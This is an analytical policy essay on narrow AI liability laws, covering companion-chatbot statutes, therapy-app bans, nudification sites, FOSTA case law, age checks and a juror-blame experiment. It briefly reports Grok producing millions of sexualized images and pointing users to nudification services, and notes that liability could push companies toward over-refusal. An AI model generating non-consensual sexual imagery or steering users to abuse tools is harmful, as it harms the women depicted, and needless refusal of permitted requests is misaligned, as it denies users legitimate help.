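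Research on medical liability shows how much precaution can be wasted. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan studied elderly Medicare patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared states that had directly limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, with states that had not. The limits reduced hospital spending on these patients by 5 to 9 percent without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients at military hospitals could not sue. This immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5 percent, and they detected no harm to patients.

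If these estimates are right, up to a tenth of the spending protected doctors more than patients. But malpractice law covers every kind of medical injury, so the finding counts against a general duty as much as against a narrow one. It is also weak evidence about diversion, because Medicare paid for the extra tests and a doctor could order them without giving up any other care. An AI company pays for its own precautions, which gives it more reason to avoid useless ones but also to cut something else.

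Medical implants are a closer parallel to the AI supply chain. Vitek, which made jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of them failed, and injured patients sued DuPont. Around the same time, patients with silicone breast implants were suing other suppliers. The implant market was tiny for these suppliers compared with the possible cost of lawsuits, so several stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents on implants then fell by 36 percent relative to patents on other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

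So lawsuits over jaw and breast implants affected people who needed implants for other parts of the body. A company that supplies AI models could similarly respond to suits over suicide by refusing to serve any mental health app. But patents measure invention, not safety, and some of the implants that were never developed might have failed too. The 36 percent drop also doesn't show how large the effect would be in AI, where a developer that stopped serving health companies might give up far more revenue than DuPont did.

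Lawsuits have also made medicine safer. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists paid very high malpractice premiums. Their professional society began studying insurers' files on closed claims in 1985 and adopted standards for monitoring patients in 1986. The files showed that many of the worst injuries came from inadequate breathing, which new monitors could detect early. *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the US Institute of Medicine, put deaths from anesthesia at about 1 in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s and 1 in 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. Lagasse (2002) disputed the later figure and estimated about 1 in 13,000 from records at two hospital networks. Better drugs and equipment would have saved some lives without any lawsuits, but the claims gave the profession a reason to act and showed which injuries to address first. The monitors also warned of many kinds of accident,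 so preventing one kind of injury helped to prevent others.

### Do lawsuits stop companies from looking?

The anesthesiologists could learn from the claims because insurers shared their files. But a company that studies its own product has to worry, as Ramakrishnan suggested, that its findings could help a plaintiff. Any liability can create this worry, but a narrow rule could concentrate it on the harm that the public most wants companies to understand.

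An experiment in the economist W. Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) suggests that the fear is reasonable. Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults hypothetical cases about car companies that had decided against a safety improvement. Participants did not treat companies more favorably for having first weighed the improvement's cost against the lives it would save. They awarded larger punitive damages against companies that had put a higher value on each life, even though a higher value should lead to safer cars. Real jurors deliberate together and hear both sides, but a company's lawyer would still find the result discouraging.

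In the most relevant real example, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's trial court found in October 2025 that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit parts of their findings about teenagers to reduce the company's liability. She therefore ordered Meta to hand over communications that attorney-client privilege would normally protect. Meta called them routine legal discussions and said it had destroyed no findings. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone, but it shows lawyers influencing research to reduce liability, which is the reason critics of liability give.

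Another Meta study is harder to interpret. In 2020, it found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents quoted by school districts that are suing the company. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed. Most of the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health came later, so Meta may have feared bad publicity more than liability. The public learned of the study because the school districts sued. Litigation can therefore discourage a company from starting research, but it can also force the company to disclose what it has already found.

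OpenAI published damaging figures while facing the Raines' lawsuit. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company released the estimate alongside evidence that its new model gave better answers, so publishing also helped its public defense. It might be slower to release a figure that showed no improvement.

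Outside researchers could study harms that a company would rather not study, but they face legal risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by researchers who test AI systems, describes how companies' terms of service usually prohibit prompts that draw out harmful answers. Researchers who send such prompts to expose a flaw can lose their accounts or face legal action. These restrictions come from contracts, not narrow liability rules, and the companies could lift them. But a company that is strictly liable for every fake nude its tool produces has less reason to let outsiders test how many it will make.

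Admitting mistakes does not always increase a company's liability. Between 2001 and 2003, the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate injuries, tell patients about errors and offer compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and the study had no comparison hospitals, so the program may explain only part of the drop. The result may also not apply to AI companies, because a hospital can apologize to one patient at a time, while an AI company that admits a flaw may be admitting it to everyone who has used the model.

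## Where would harmful uses of AI go?

Even a company that prevents every prohibited use of its own product can't control how people use other products. Someone whose request Grok refuses can turn to an exempt product, a general-purpose chatbot, a website run from abroad, or an open-weight model run at home. Most of the AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured this switching, so claims about it are largely predictions. The main exception is the market for fake nudes, which researchers have tracked through several crackdowns.

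### Chatbots built into larger services

Oregon's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), defines a companion as a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law exempts customer-service software, smart speakers and some video game characters, among other things, but it doesn't exempt a chatbot merely because it is part of a larger service.

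In early 2026, legislators in six other states took up similar bills. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. In March, Transformer expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee, but the bill's text became law in April as part of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which also regulates farm data.

Nebraska's act excludes "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program" if the larger product is not a conversational AI service. A social network is not one, so a chatbot inside it appears to be exempt, while the same chatbot in its own app has to comply, even though a teenager could have the same conversation in either place.

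| Product | Oregon's SB 1546 | Nebraska's LB 525 |
|---|---|---|
| App built for companionship | Covered | Covered |
| General chatbot with its own app | Covered only if it behaves like a companion | Covered |
| Chatbot inside a social network | Covered only if it behaves like a companion | Apparently exempt |
| Smart speaker | Exempt | Exempt |
| Customer-service bot | Exempt | Exempt |

Nebraska's act covers any public program that mainly simulates human conversation, a much broader definition than Oregon's. A definition that broad needs some exemptions, since a recipe website's assistant probably doesn't need a suicide protocol. This is the industry's best argument for exemptions. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Hawaii's legislature to return to an earlier definition that left out built-in features, calling it more precise. But Nebraska's exemption depends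 on where a chatbot appears, and a chatbot on a social network can discuss suicide as readily as one with its own app.

Google supported several of these bills. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists the company among those who testified in favor and lists no opponents, and the Hawaii Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* also records its support. Transformer reports that Google supported Arizona's bill too, and that a Google representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing in March. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, goes further in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, saying that Google's lobbyists wrote Colorado's bill. The bills' shared wording suggests a common source, but public testimony doesn't establish who drafted it. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose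 members include Google, told Transformer he had seen no model bill, though Google had been "consistent on what they want to see."

Critics worry most that a weak law will take the place of a stronger one. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that legislators would feel they had fixed the problem while minors remained unprotected. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a similar dispute in California in 2025, when Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the state's pediatricians withdrew their support for SB 243 after late amendments weakened it. The Tech Oversight Project objected to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers and to the loss of outside audits. The bill's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, answered that he would have liked the strongest possible protections but needed a bill the legislature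 would pass and the governor would sign.

Not every state kept the exemption. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* contained it when introduced, but the House had removed it by April 20. A Senate committee then proposed a narrower exemption that would not cover features of social media platforms or products designed to simulate companionship. A social network's chatbot would have to comply under either the House or the Senate committee version. Hawaii's final law is the only one of 12 such state laws with no exceptions for business chatbots or narrow functions, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

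How a state enforces its law matters as much as whom the law covers. In Nebraska, only the attorney general can sue, and a committee changed the bill to say that the attorney general "may" enforce it instead of "shall." Civil penalties start at $1,000 per violation and are capped at $500,000 per operator. An operator penalized at the minimum rate reaches the cap after 500 violations, and further violations don't increase the penalty, although it could still owe actual damages. Minnesota can seek $500,000 for a single fake nude. Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) puts Colorado's penalty at $20,000 per violation, with no cap.

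Nobody can yet say whether risky conversations will move to exempt chatbots, because nine of the 12 laws take effect in 2027. Companies might move them there by building a chatbot into a social network or browser instead of selling it separately, though a start-up that makes only a companion app could not do this. The move might do little harm if exempt products are already safe. Google told Hawaii's legislators that Gemini already had content safeguards and suicide protocols, according to Aloha State Daily's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026). But a company can weaken a voluntary safeguard without breaking the law.

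### From therapy apps to general chatbots

In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban covers anyone who would "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" such a service, as quoted by the Consumer Federation of America. The maximum fine is $10,000, according to eMarketer's *AI therapy banned in Illinois*.

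Within days of the Illinois law, Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, had stopped letting people in the state set up profiles. The law did not ban meditation guides such as Calm. Earkick, another mental health app, stayed in Illinois. Newsday reported that its website had changed its description of the chatbot from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care."

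ChatGPT and other general chatbots also remained available. Ash told its Illinois users that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving free the "unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate," as Fortune (2025) reported. Ash had a commercial reason to say so, and its reading of the law is open to dispute. *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* takes the ban to cover therapy from general-purpose models too. The word "provide" supports that view, since a chatbot could provide therapy without advertising it. Even so, the ban is easier to enforce against an app that sells itself as a therapist, because a regulator would have to examine private conversations to show that ChatGPT had acted as one.

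The law therefore puts the most pressure on companies that describe their products candidly. Earkick's new label may have lowered its legal risk without changing any of its chatbot's conversations. Nebraska's act has a similar weakness. It forbids operators to program a chatbot to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental health care, so an operator can comply by deleting the statement.

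Whether Illinois residents are worse off depends on how many moved from Ash to a general chatbot and how the two compare. The *Illinois follows Nevada* article cites a study in which many general-purpose chatbots responded badly to simulated mental health problems, but this doesn't show that specialized apps do better. Earkick, for instance, was never designed to prevent suicide.

Total traffic would not settle the question either. ChatGPT has so many users that everyone who left Ash in Illinois could join it without visibly changing its traffic. A better study would survey people who had used a therapy app before the ban, ask what they used afterwards, and compare them with a matched group in a state without a ban. Opportunities for such a study are growing. By September 2026, at least seven other states, including Nevada, Utah and Tennessee, had laws specifically on mental health chatbots,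 according to Tobey and colleagues.

### Nudification sites after the crackdowns

Nudification websites are a simple substitute for a mainstream image tool, since a customer just uploads a photograph and pays for the result. Ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Visits to one site's main address had more than doubled from their monthly average earlier in the year. Because the total barely grew, some of that site's new visitors probably came from competitors.

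The sites kept this traffic despite considerable pressure. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 of them, which led to two settlements and the closure of 11 sites in California, according to Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. Google deleted three apps from its store after Indicator's reporters identified them. Lakatos concludes in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the market as a whole had adapted. Even with flat traffic, the pressure may have had an effect, because image tools were improving quickly and the sites might have grown much faster without the lawsuits and removals.

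These services also adapted their marketing. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's study for the network-analysis company Graphika, followed them from August 2025 to March 2026. Their social media advertisements had mostly stopped mentioning undressing and used vaguer phrases with censored pictures. About 45,000 accounts on X, most of them probably automated, had posted more than 74,000 promotions for one service in 11 months. The posts Patane examined drew little or no engagement, so the promotions reached far fewer people than their number suggests.

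Researchers have a better measure of what happened when a large site closed. MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sharing fake pornography, shut down on May 5, 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums:

1. They counted weekly posts in each forum's sections for fake or AI-made images, and in its other pornography sections.
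2. For each section on fakes, they found the mix of other sections that best matched its activity before the House vote.
3. They used this mix to estimate how many posts the section would have received without the vote and the closure.
4. They subtracted the estimate from the actual number.
5. They repeated the calculation for the other sections, to see whether gaps as striking also appeared where the law should have had no effect.

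| Section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A: fakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Forum B: AI-generated | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Forum B: fakes | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Forum B: celebrities | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |
| A large anonymous forum: adult requests | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |

Three of the five sections grew more sharply than any section used for comparison, and none showed a clear fall. This is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not reduce activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that users moved there from MrDeepfakes. An earlier count found 48,734 posts on that site, or about 134 a week over its seven years of operation. Forum A alone gained more than five times that many a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the end, most of the growth must have come from elsewhere.

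The effect attributed to the law could instead come from better image generators, which would increase posts of fakes without affecting other pornography. Posts on Forum A also began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. On Forum B, users choose their own tags, and some may have started to tag their pictures "AI-generated" instead of "celebrities."

The study also ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to meet the Act's 48-hour deadline for taking images down. It therefore tested how people reacted to a new criminal law and the loss of one site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the forums were already taking images down.

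Enforcement went further in June 2026, when federal authorities used the Act to seize two domain names that published fake nudes of famous women, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). Those sites distributed images, so the seizure did not affect the tools for making them. An operator abroad can also register another domain name, though regular visitors then have to find it.

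Offshore operators depend on companies that American courts can reach. Indicator found that five of the ten leading nudification sites used services from Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, and that six let customers log in with a Google account. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools since September 10, 2025. MrDeepfakes closed after what it called a "critical service provider" permanently withdrew its service. A rule aimed at these suppliers might work better than one aimed only at the sites. But it would also encourage collateral censorship by web hosts, which may earn only a few dollars a month from a customer.

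### Open-weight models

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, even the suppliers are no longer involved. But the user needs some skill to install the software and choose a suitable model, and a computer powerful enough to run it.

That requirement protects potential victims less than it seems to, because one skilled person can make images for many others. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the anonymous forum's request section and classified 86 percent as requests for fake sexual images. Other users then made and posted the images. Most requests seemed to concern private individuals, often a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. The researchers did not collect the images, so they can't tell from their data how many came from open-weight models and how many from commercial sites.

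Even a reliable count of the images made with each model would be hard to interpret, because a nudification website can run an open-weight model for customers who need no more skill than a Grok user. The useful number for estimating displacement is the share of offenders who could and would run a model themselves, or who know someone willing to do it for them.

Liability could fall on the original developer, on whoever adapts the model for abuse, or on the website that hosts the adapted files. All three are hard to hold liable. Minnesota's law exempts tools that require the user's own technical skill, so it may cover a website built on a model but not the model file itself. Nebraska's chatbot act shields model developers from liability for what another company's service does. The person who adapts a model may be anonymous and unable to pay damages. The host can be identified and has money,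 but it could invoke Section 230 against anything except a federal criminal charge.

Hosts may respond to the prospect of liability anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that a large model-sharing site changed its policies before the Take It Down Act became law because it expected closer scrutiny. Copies of a banned file can circulate elsewhere, but a beginner is less likely to find them.

### Casual and determined offenders

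Defenders of narrow rules can accept all of this and still expect the rules to work. They could argue that most people who make a fake nude act on impulse because a tool is at hand, and that only a determined minority would look for another tool if the first one blocked the request.

Suppose 1,000 people use a mainstream tool to make fake nudes. Of these, 900 are casual users who make one image each, and 100 are determined users who make 20 each. The tool then blocks such requests. Four-fifths of the casual users give up, while everyone else switches to another service:

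| | Casual users | Determined users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making images, before | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| People making images, after | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| Images, before | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Images, after | 180 | 2,000 | 2,180 |

In this invented example, the number of offenders falls by 72 percent, but the number of images falls by only 25 percent. The drop in offenders may matter more if each casual user targets a different classmate. If determined users also target many private individuals, as the forum requests suggest some do, the drop in images is a better guide to the harm that remains. The argument depends on the real numbers.

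The Grok case supports the claim that easy access matters. RAINN gave Minnesota's legislators an estimate of 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 273,000 a day. The ten leading nudification sites together drew about 323,000 visits a day in October 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a visitor may make several images or none, and many sexualized images are not nudes. But a single mainstream product seems to have approached the scale of an established market within days of adding one-click editing. It's unlikely that everyone who made these images with Grok had already been making them elsewhere.

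Users may not have stopped trying to make these images when Grok began to refuse. The estimate covers only the 11 days after the feature appeared, so it cannot show how far volumes fell once xAI added limits in January 2026. xAI could measure that from its own records. To detect displacement, a researcher would also need weekly traffic to nudification sites for the same months. A jump in visits just after the new limits would suggest that users had moved, while flat traffic would suggest that many had given up.

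Whether users move elsewhere depends largely on how easy the easiest remaining substitute is to use. Installing an open-weight model would put off most casual users, but opening another website would not. When Pornhub withdrew from states with age-check laws, searches for its main competitor rose by almost half. As long as nudification sites can advertise on Facebook, someone refused by Grok may not even have to search for one. Narrow rules for mainstream tools should therefore prevent more harm where authorities also make those sites harder to find.

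Each image could still do less harm if users move from Grok to a separate website. X users could ask Grok for an altered picture in a public reply, where the woman's followers would see it. A separate website gives the user a file, which he must then choose to publish somewhere that will keep it up. Some users will only look at it, which still abuses the woman but spares her the public humiliation.

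Grok has also helped people find substitutes. When some X users asked it which app had altered an image, or which app was best, Patane found that Grok named nudification services and linked to them. Some of those users may have been promoting the services, and Patane does not estimate how common this was. Minnesota's law covers people who advertise nudification tools, but a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as an advertisement.

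## Is the trouble narrow liability itself, or poor drafting?

FOSTA disappointed many of its supporters as well as its opponents, and both groups complain about its wording. According to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA*, technology lobbyists obtained a phrase that left the law almost useless to victims. Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* describes the law's exceptions as broad and confusing, and links them to the closure of services that had little to do with trafficking. If the wording is at fault, a better-written law could spare lawful services and still help victims. Critics such as Inserra doubt this because they expect any company that can be penalized for leaving content up to remove too much.

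Both complaints about the wording can be right, because they concern different parts of the law. Websites feared a new crime with undefined terms, while courts have narrowly read the exception to Section 230 that victims needed.

### Vague standards

Calfee and Craswell (1985) explain in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* why a vague standard can make a company too careful or not careful enough. Taking more care reduces the harm a company might have to pay for and improves its chance of persuading a court that it was careful enough to owe nothing. Avoiding liability saves the company a lot of money but doesn't benefit the public, since the harm is just as bad whoever pays for it. The company may therefore take more care than is worthwhile. But a company that may escape liability anyway has less reason to prevent harm.

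Let *x* be the risk that a company takes, *L*(*x*) the expected harm, and *F*(*x*) the chance that a court finds the risk unacceptable. A liable company pays for all the harm. If *x*₀ is the best level of risk for society as a whole, the company will be too careful when

*F*′(*x*₀) · *L*(*x*₀) > [1 − *F*(*x*₀)] · *L*′(*x*₀).

Here *F*′ is how fast the chance of liability rises with risk, and *L*′ is how fast the harm rises. If the company knows roughly where a court will draw the line, a little more caution greatly reduces its chance of liability, so the left side is large. If the line could be almost anywhere, the same caution barely changes that chance, and the company takes too little care.

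Suppose a chatbot company can spend between $1 million and $5 million on safeguards, and pays for all the harm if a court finds it spent too little. The table shows its expected cost under three standards, in millions of dollars, with the chance of liability in parentheses. The lowest cost in each column is in bold.

| Spending | Expected harm | Spending plus harm | Company's cost: clear standard | Company's cost: slightly uncertain | Company's cost: very uncertain |
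|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 6.40 (54%) |
| 2 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (100%) | 7.85 (90%) | **5.38** (52%) |
| 3 | 5 | **8** | **3** (0%) | 5.50 (50%) | 5.50 (50%) |
| 4 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4 (0%) | **4.44** (10%) | 6.11 (48%) |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 (0%) | 5 (0%) | 6.84 (46%) |

Society does best if the company spends $3 million, which it does under a clear standard set at that level. It spends $4 million under the slightly uncertain standard and only $2 million under the very uncertain one. The two uncertain standards are equally strict on average, since a company that spent $3 million would have an even chance of being held liable under either.

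In the model, the company knows the odds of liability and doesn't mind risk. FOSTA's early targets faced prison and could only guess at the odds. Hacking//Hustling's *FOSTA in a Legal Context* notes that they reacted before any court had interpreted the law's changes to Section 230. They could also reduce the chance of liability to zero by closing the service, an option the example leaves out.

### How courts read FOSTA

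The reach of FOSTA's new crime depends on the words "promote or facilitate." In 2020 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, said "facilitate" might mean making prostitution easier in any way. It allowed a challenge to the law by Alex Andrews, who ran a website where sex workers warned one another about violent clients.

Three years later, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the law in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023) but read "promote or facilitate" more narrowly, to mean aiding and abetting prostitution. On that reading, the crime does not cover general advocacy, safety advice for sex workers or archiving old web pages.

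There is little sign that these rulings brought services back. Nobody seems to have counted them, and the Erotic Review had readmitted American visitors in December 2019, before either ruling. EFF welcomed the narrower reading but said it left online intermediaries uncertain. Techdirt's *DC Circuit Says FOSTA Is Perfectly Constitutional, Nothing To See Here* asserts that many companies still refuse to host such speech for fear of lawsuits, though this is an impression rather than a count. Only a definition in the bill itself could have influenced Craigslist's decision to close its personals, and by 2023 the people who had used them had had five years to find other sites.

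FOSTA's exception for trafficking victims turned out much narrower than its supporters had hoped. It lets a victim sue a website if "the conduct underlying the claim" breaks the federal criminal law on sex trafficking, but it doesn't say whose conduct counts. The plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit case *Does v. Reddit* (2022) were mostly parents who had found sexual images of their children on Reddit. Together they had contacted the company hundreds of times. They argued that a user's crime was enough, but the court held that Reddit itself must have broken the criminal law, by knowingly assisting trafficking and knowingly benefiting from it. Leaving reported images up didn't meet that standard, because it suggested only that Reddit had "turned a blind eye" to them.

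A hotel, by contrast, can be liable under the older civil statute if it should have known it was profiting from trafficking. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation says technology lobbyists defended the disputed phrase as a way to apply a single federal definition of trafficking, then told courts the phrase required proof of a crime.

But the industry had also publicly asked for a knowledge requirement. As the Ninth Circuit recounts, the Internet Association, a trade group, told senators in 2017 that the bill would bring a flood of frivolous suits because it did not require actual knowledge. The Senate then rewrote the bill. Representative Ann Wagner, who had introduced the House bill, complained that the new version might not help victims. So the narrow exception was probably a deliberate compromise, and clearer wording might only have made that more obvious.

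Its effect on victims can be severe. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* (2026), a victim of child sex trafficking sued the operators of XVideos. She said she had been asking them since at least 2017 to remove videos of her abuse. Two of the three judges rejected her trafficking claim, partly because she had not told the company about the trafficking itself until her lawyer wrote in 2020. The company took the videos down that year. The decision sets no precedent, but it follows *Reddit*. In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case against X.

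Another victim did better against a company that had published nothing. G.G. ran away from home at 13, and a trafficker advertised her on Backpage. She and her mother sued Salesforce, which had sold Backpage customized software and years of support. In *G.G. v. Salesforce.com* (2023), the Seventh Circuit let the case proceed. Because the suit did not treat Salesforce as a publisher, Section 230 did not protect it and the older civil standard applied. That standard required only that Salesforce should have known about Backpage's trafficking, even if it had never heard of G.G.

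The National Center on Sexual Exploitation says it knows of only one company that has been successfully sued under FOSTA, Salesforce. But in that case the Seventh Circuit expressly left FOSTA's meaning undecided, so the ruling offers little evidence of whether the 2018 law works.

### Companies that do not look

Requiring actual knowledge protects a small forum that could not have known what a user posted, but it also gives a company a reason not to find out. Suppose 100 illegal videos reach a site each year. If the site scans its uploads, it finds 80 of them, removes 70 in time and mishandles the other 10.

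| Standard | Videos it is liable for without scanning | Videos it is liable for with scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | 0 | 10 |
| "Should have known," if a court expects scanning | 80 | 10 |
| Strict liability | 100 | 30 |

Scanning prevents harm from 70 videos but increases the site's liability under an actual-knowledge standard. Under strict liability, scanning reduces what the site owes, but its precautions are no defense for the 20 videos the scan missed. The risk with Minnesota's HF 1606 is that a company may prefer to remove the whole feature if enough violations remain after it has done everything reasonable.

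The *WebGroup* dissent shows how reviewing content could expose a company to liability. Judge Sidney Fitzwater would have let the trafficking claim proceed, partly because WebGroup allegedly reviewed videos before they appeared. He thought this review might itself show that the company knew about the trafficking. The plaintiff would have had less evidence against a site that reviewed nothing.

A "should have known" standard reduces this advantage. The Seventh Circuit refused to require knowledge of a particular victim because a company could then "simply bury its head in the sand." But the standard brings back vagueness, since a company has to guess how hard a court will expect it to look. The dissenting judge in *Salesforce* feared that liability would extend to nearly every business that gave Backpage regular, personalized service. Goldman reports in *The 7th Circuit's Section 230 Jurisprudence's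 Impact on FOSTA Cases* that a Texas court later dismissed a similar claim because Salesforce had no reason to know about the particular plaintiff. That court thought any looser rule would amount to strict liability.

Chatbot companies already face this dilemma. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) recounts the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, some with over 90 percent confidence. The family says the company never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If the allegation is true, some of the family's strongest evidence comes from a safety tool. A law requiring every operator to have such a tool would remove the advantage of going without one.

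### Knowing who is a child

Two bipartisan Senate bills differ on whether a company must find out its users' ages. The GUARD Act would require age checks and would not accept a birth date that the user types in. The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz and two other senators introduced in April 2026, relies on parents instead. It expressly does not require age checks, because its sponsors consider them a threat to privacy.

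| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Required for companion chatbots | Not required |
| Children under 13 | No companion chatbots | Account managed by a parent |
| Ages 13 to 17 | No companion chatbots | Account with a parent's consent |
| Penalties | Include criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offense | Civil only |
| Chatbots inside larger services | Can be covered | May fall outside |

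Nhando points out that the CHATBOT Act protects only users the company has already identified as minors. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 gets none of these protections, and the company has little reason to question the claim. The GUARD Act requires companies to check whether users are minors, so they benefit less from not knowing.

Age checks also make mistakes. Suppose a companion app has a million users, including 100,000 minors, half of whom lie about their age. If the law relies on stated ages, it protects 50,000 minors. A check that catches 90 percent of minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults would protect 90,000 minors but lock out 45,000 adults until they proved their age. Criminal fines would encourage the company to make the check stricter, which would lock out more adults. The CHATBOT Act avoids wrongly locking out adults but leaves more children unprotected.

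Neither bill would have required OpenAI to act on any of the 377 flagged messages. According to Nhando, neither requires companies to test products for child safety before release, and neither settles whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. A company could therefore follow every rule about accounts and ages and still respond badly to a suicidal teenager.

On May 21, 2026, three weeks after the committee vote, the GUARD Act was awaiting consideration by the full Senate, and the CHATBOT Act was about a month old. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

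### When jurors blame the AI

Even a well-written duty of care may end up before a jury, and jurors may blame the AI system, which nobody can sue. In a November 2026 experiment, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined where that blame goes. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. In both cases, the participants did the following:

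1. They divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself.
2. They divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into money, then divided it a third time while a calculator showed what each party might owe.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. They and a few others gave 97 answers that blamed the AI. In 71 of those answers, at least part of the AI's share of the fault later went to the victim or the user instead of the company.

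Some of this shift comes from scaling up the other shares when the AI's is removed. Three participants gave the victim 10 percent of the fault in one case, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Scaling the first three shares to total 100 gives the victim about 12, the company 47 and the user 41, and one of the participants did that. Another raised the victim to 25 and the user to 45, and cut the company to 30. The victim or user gained more than scaling would explain in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent). This is a better measure of misplaced blame than the 73 percent for all shifts, which would be right only if the company should take on the AI's whole share.

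The experiment also tested liability cliffs, where a small change in fault causes a large change in what someone owes. In some states, for example, a victim who is half at fault recovers nothing. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any one defendant. If a $100,000 loss is 98 percent the user's fault, 1 percent the company's and 1 percent the victim's, the company could owe $99,000 instead of $1,000.

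Participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross a cliff. They did so in 10 of 258 answers after learning about a cliff rule, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only about rules without cliffs. None of the four cliff rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the cliff by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 7.6. Participants who crossed did not mention the money in their explanations. One cut the victim's fault from 50 percent to 49 and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation.

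Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They note that Nevada and Oregon usually limit each careless defendant to its own share but keep a similar exception for toxic spills. The proposal would help a victim if the jury moved blame from the AI to a user with no money. It would not help if the jury found the company faultless or moved the blame to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers with no shift to the user.

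They also infer that jurors would rarely invent fault to make an innocent company pay. The experiment gives this only modest support. It did not tell participants whether the user could pay, and a user's inability to pay is the main reason a sympathetic juror would want to involve the company. Participants also didn't deliberate or hear from lawyers. The results don't rule out an effect of almost 15 points for the version of joint and several liability that applies to a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault.

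The experiment measured jurors' behavior, not companies'. A company that could owe $99,000 for being 1 percent at fault has much more reason to refuse a borderline request. The proposal covers a narrow range of technology but a wide range of harms, so it could increase over-refusal on many subjects.

### Repairs

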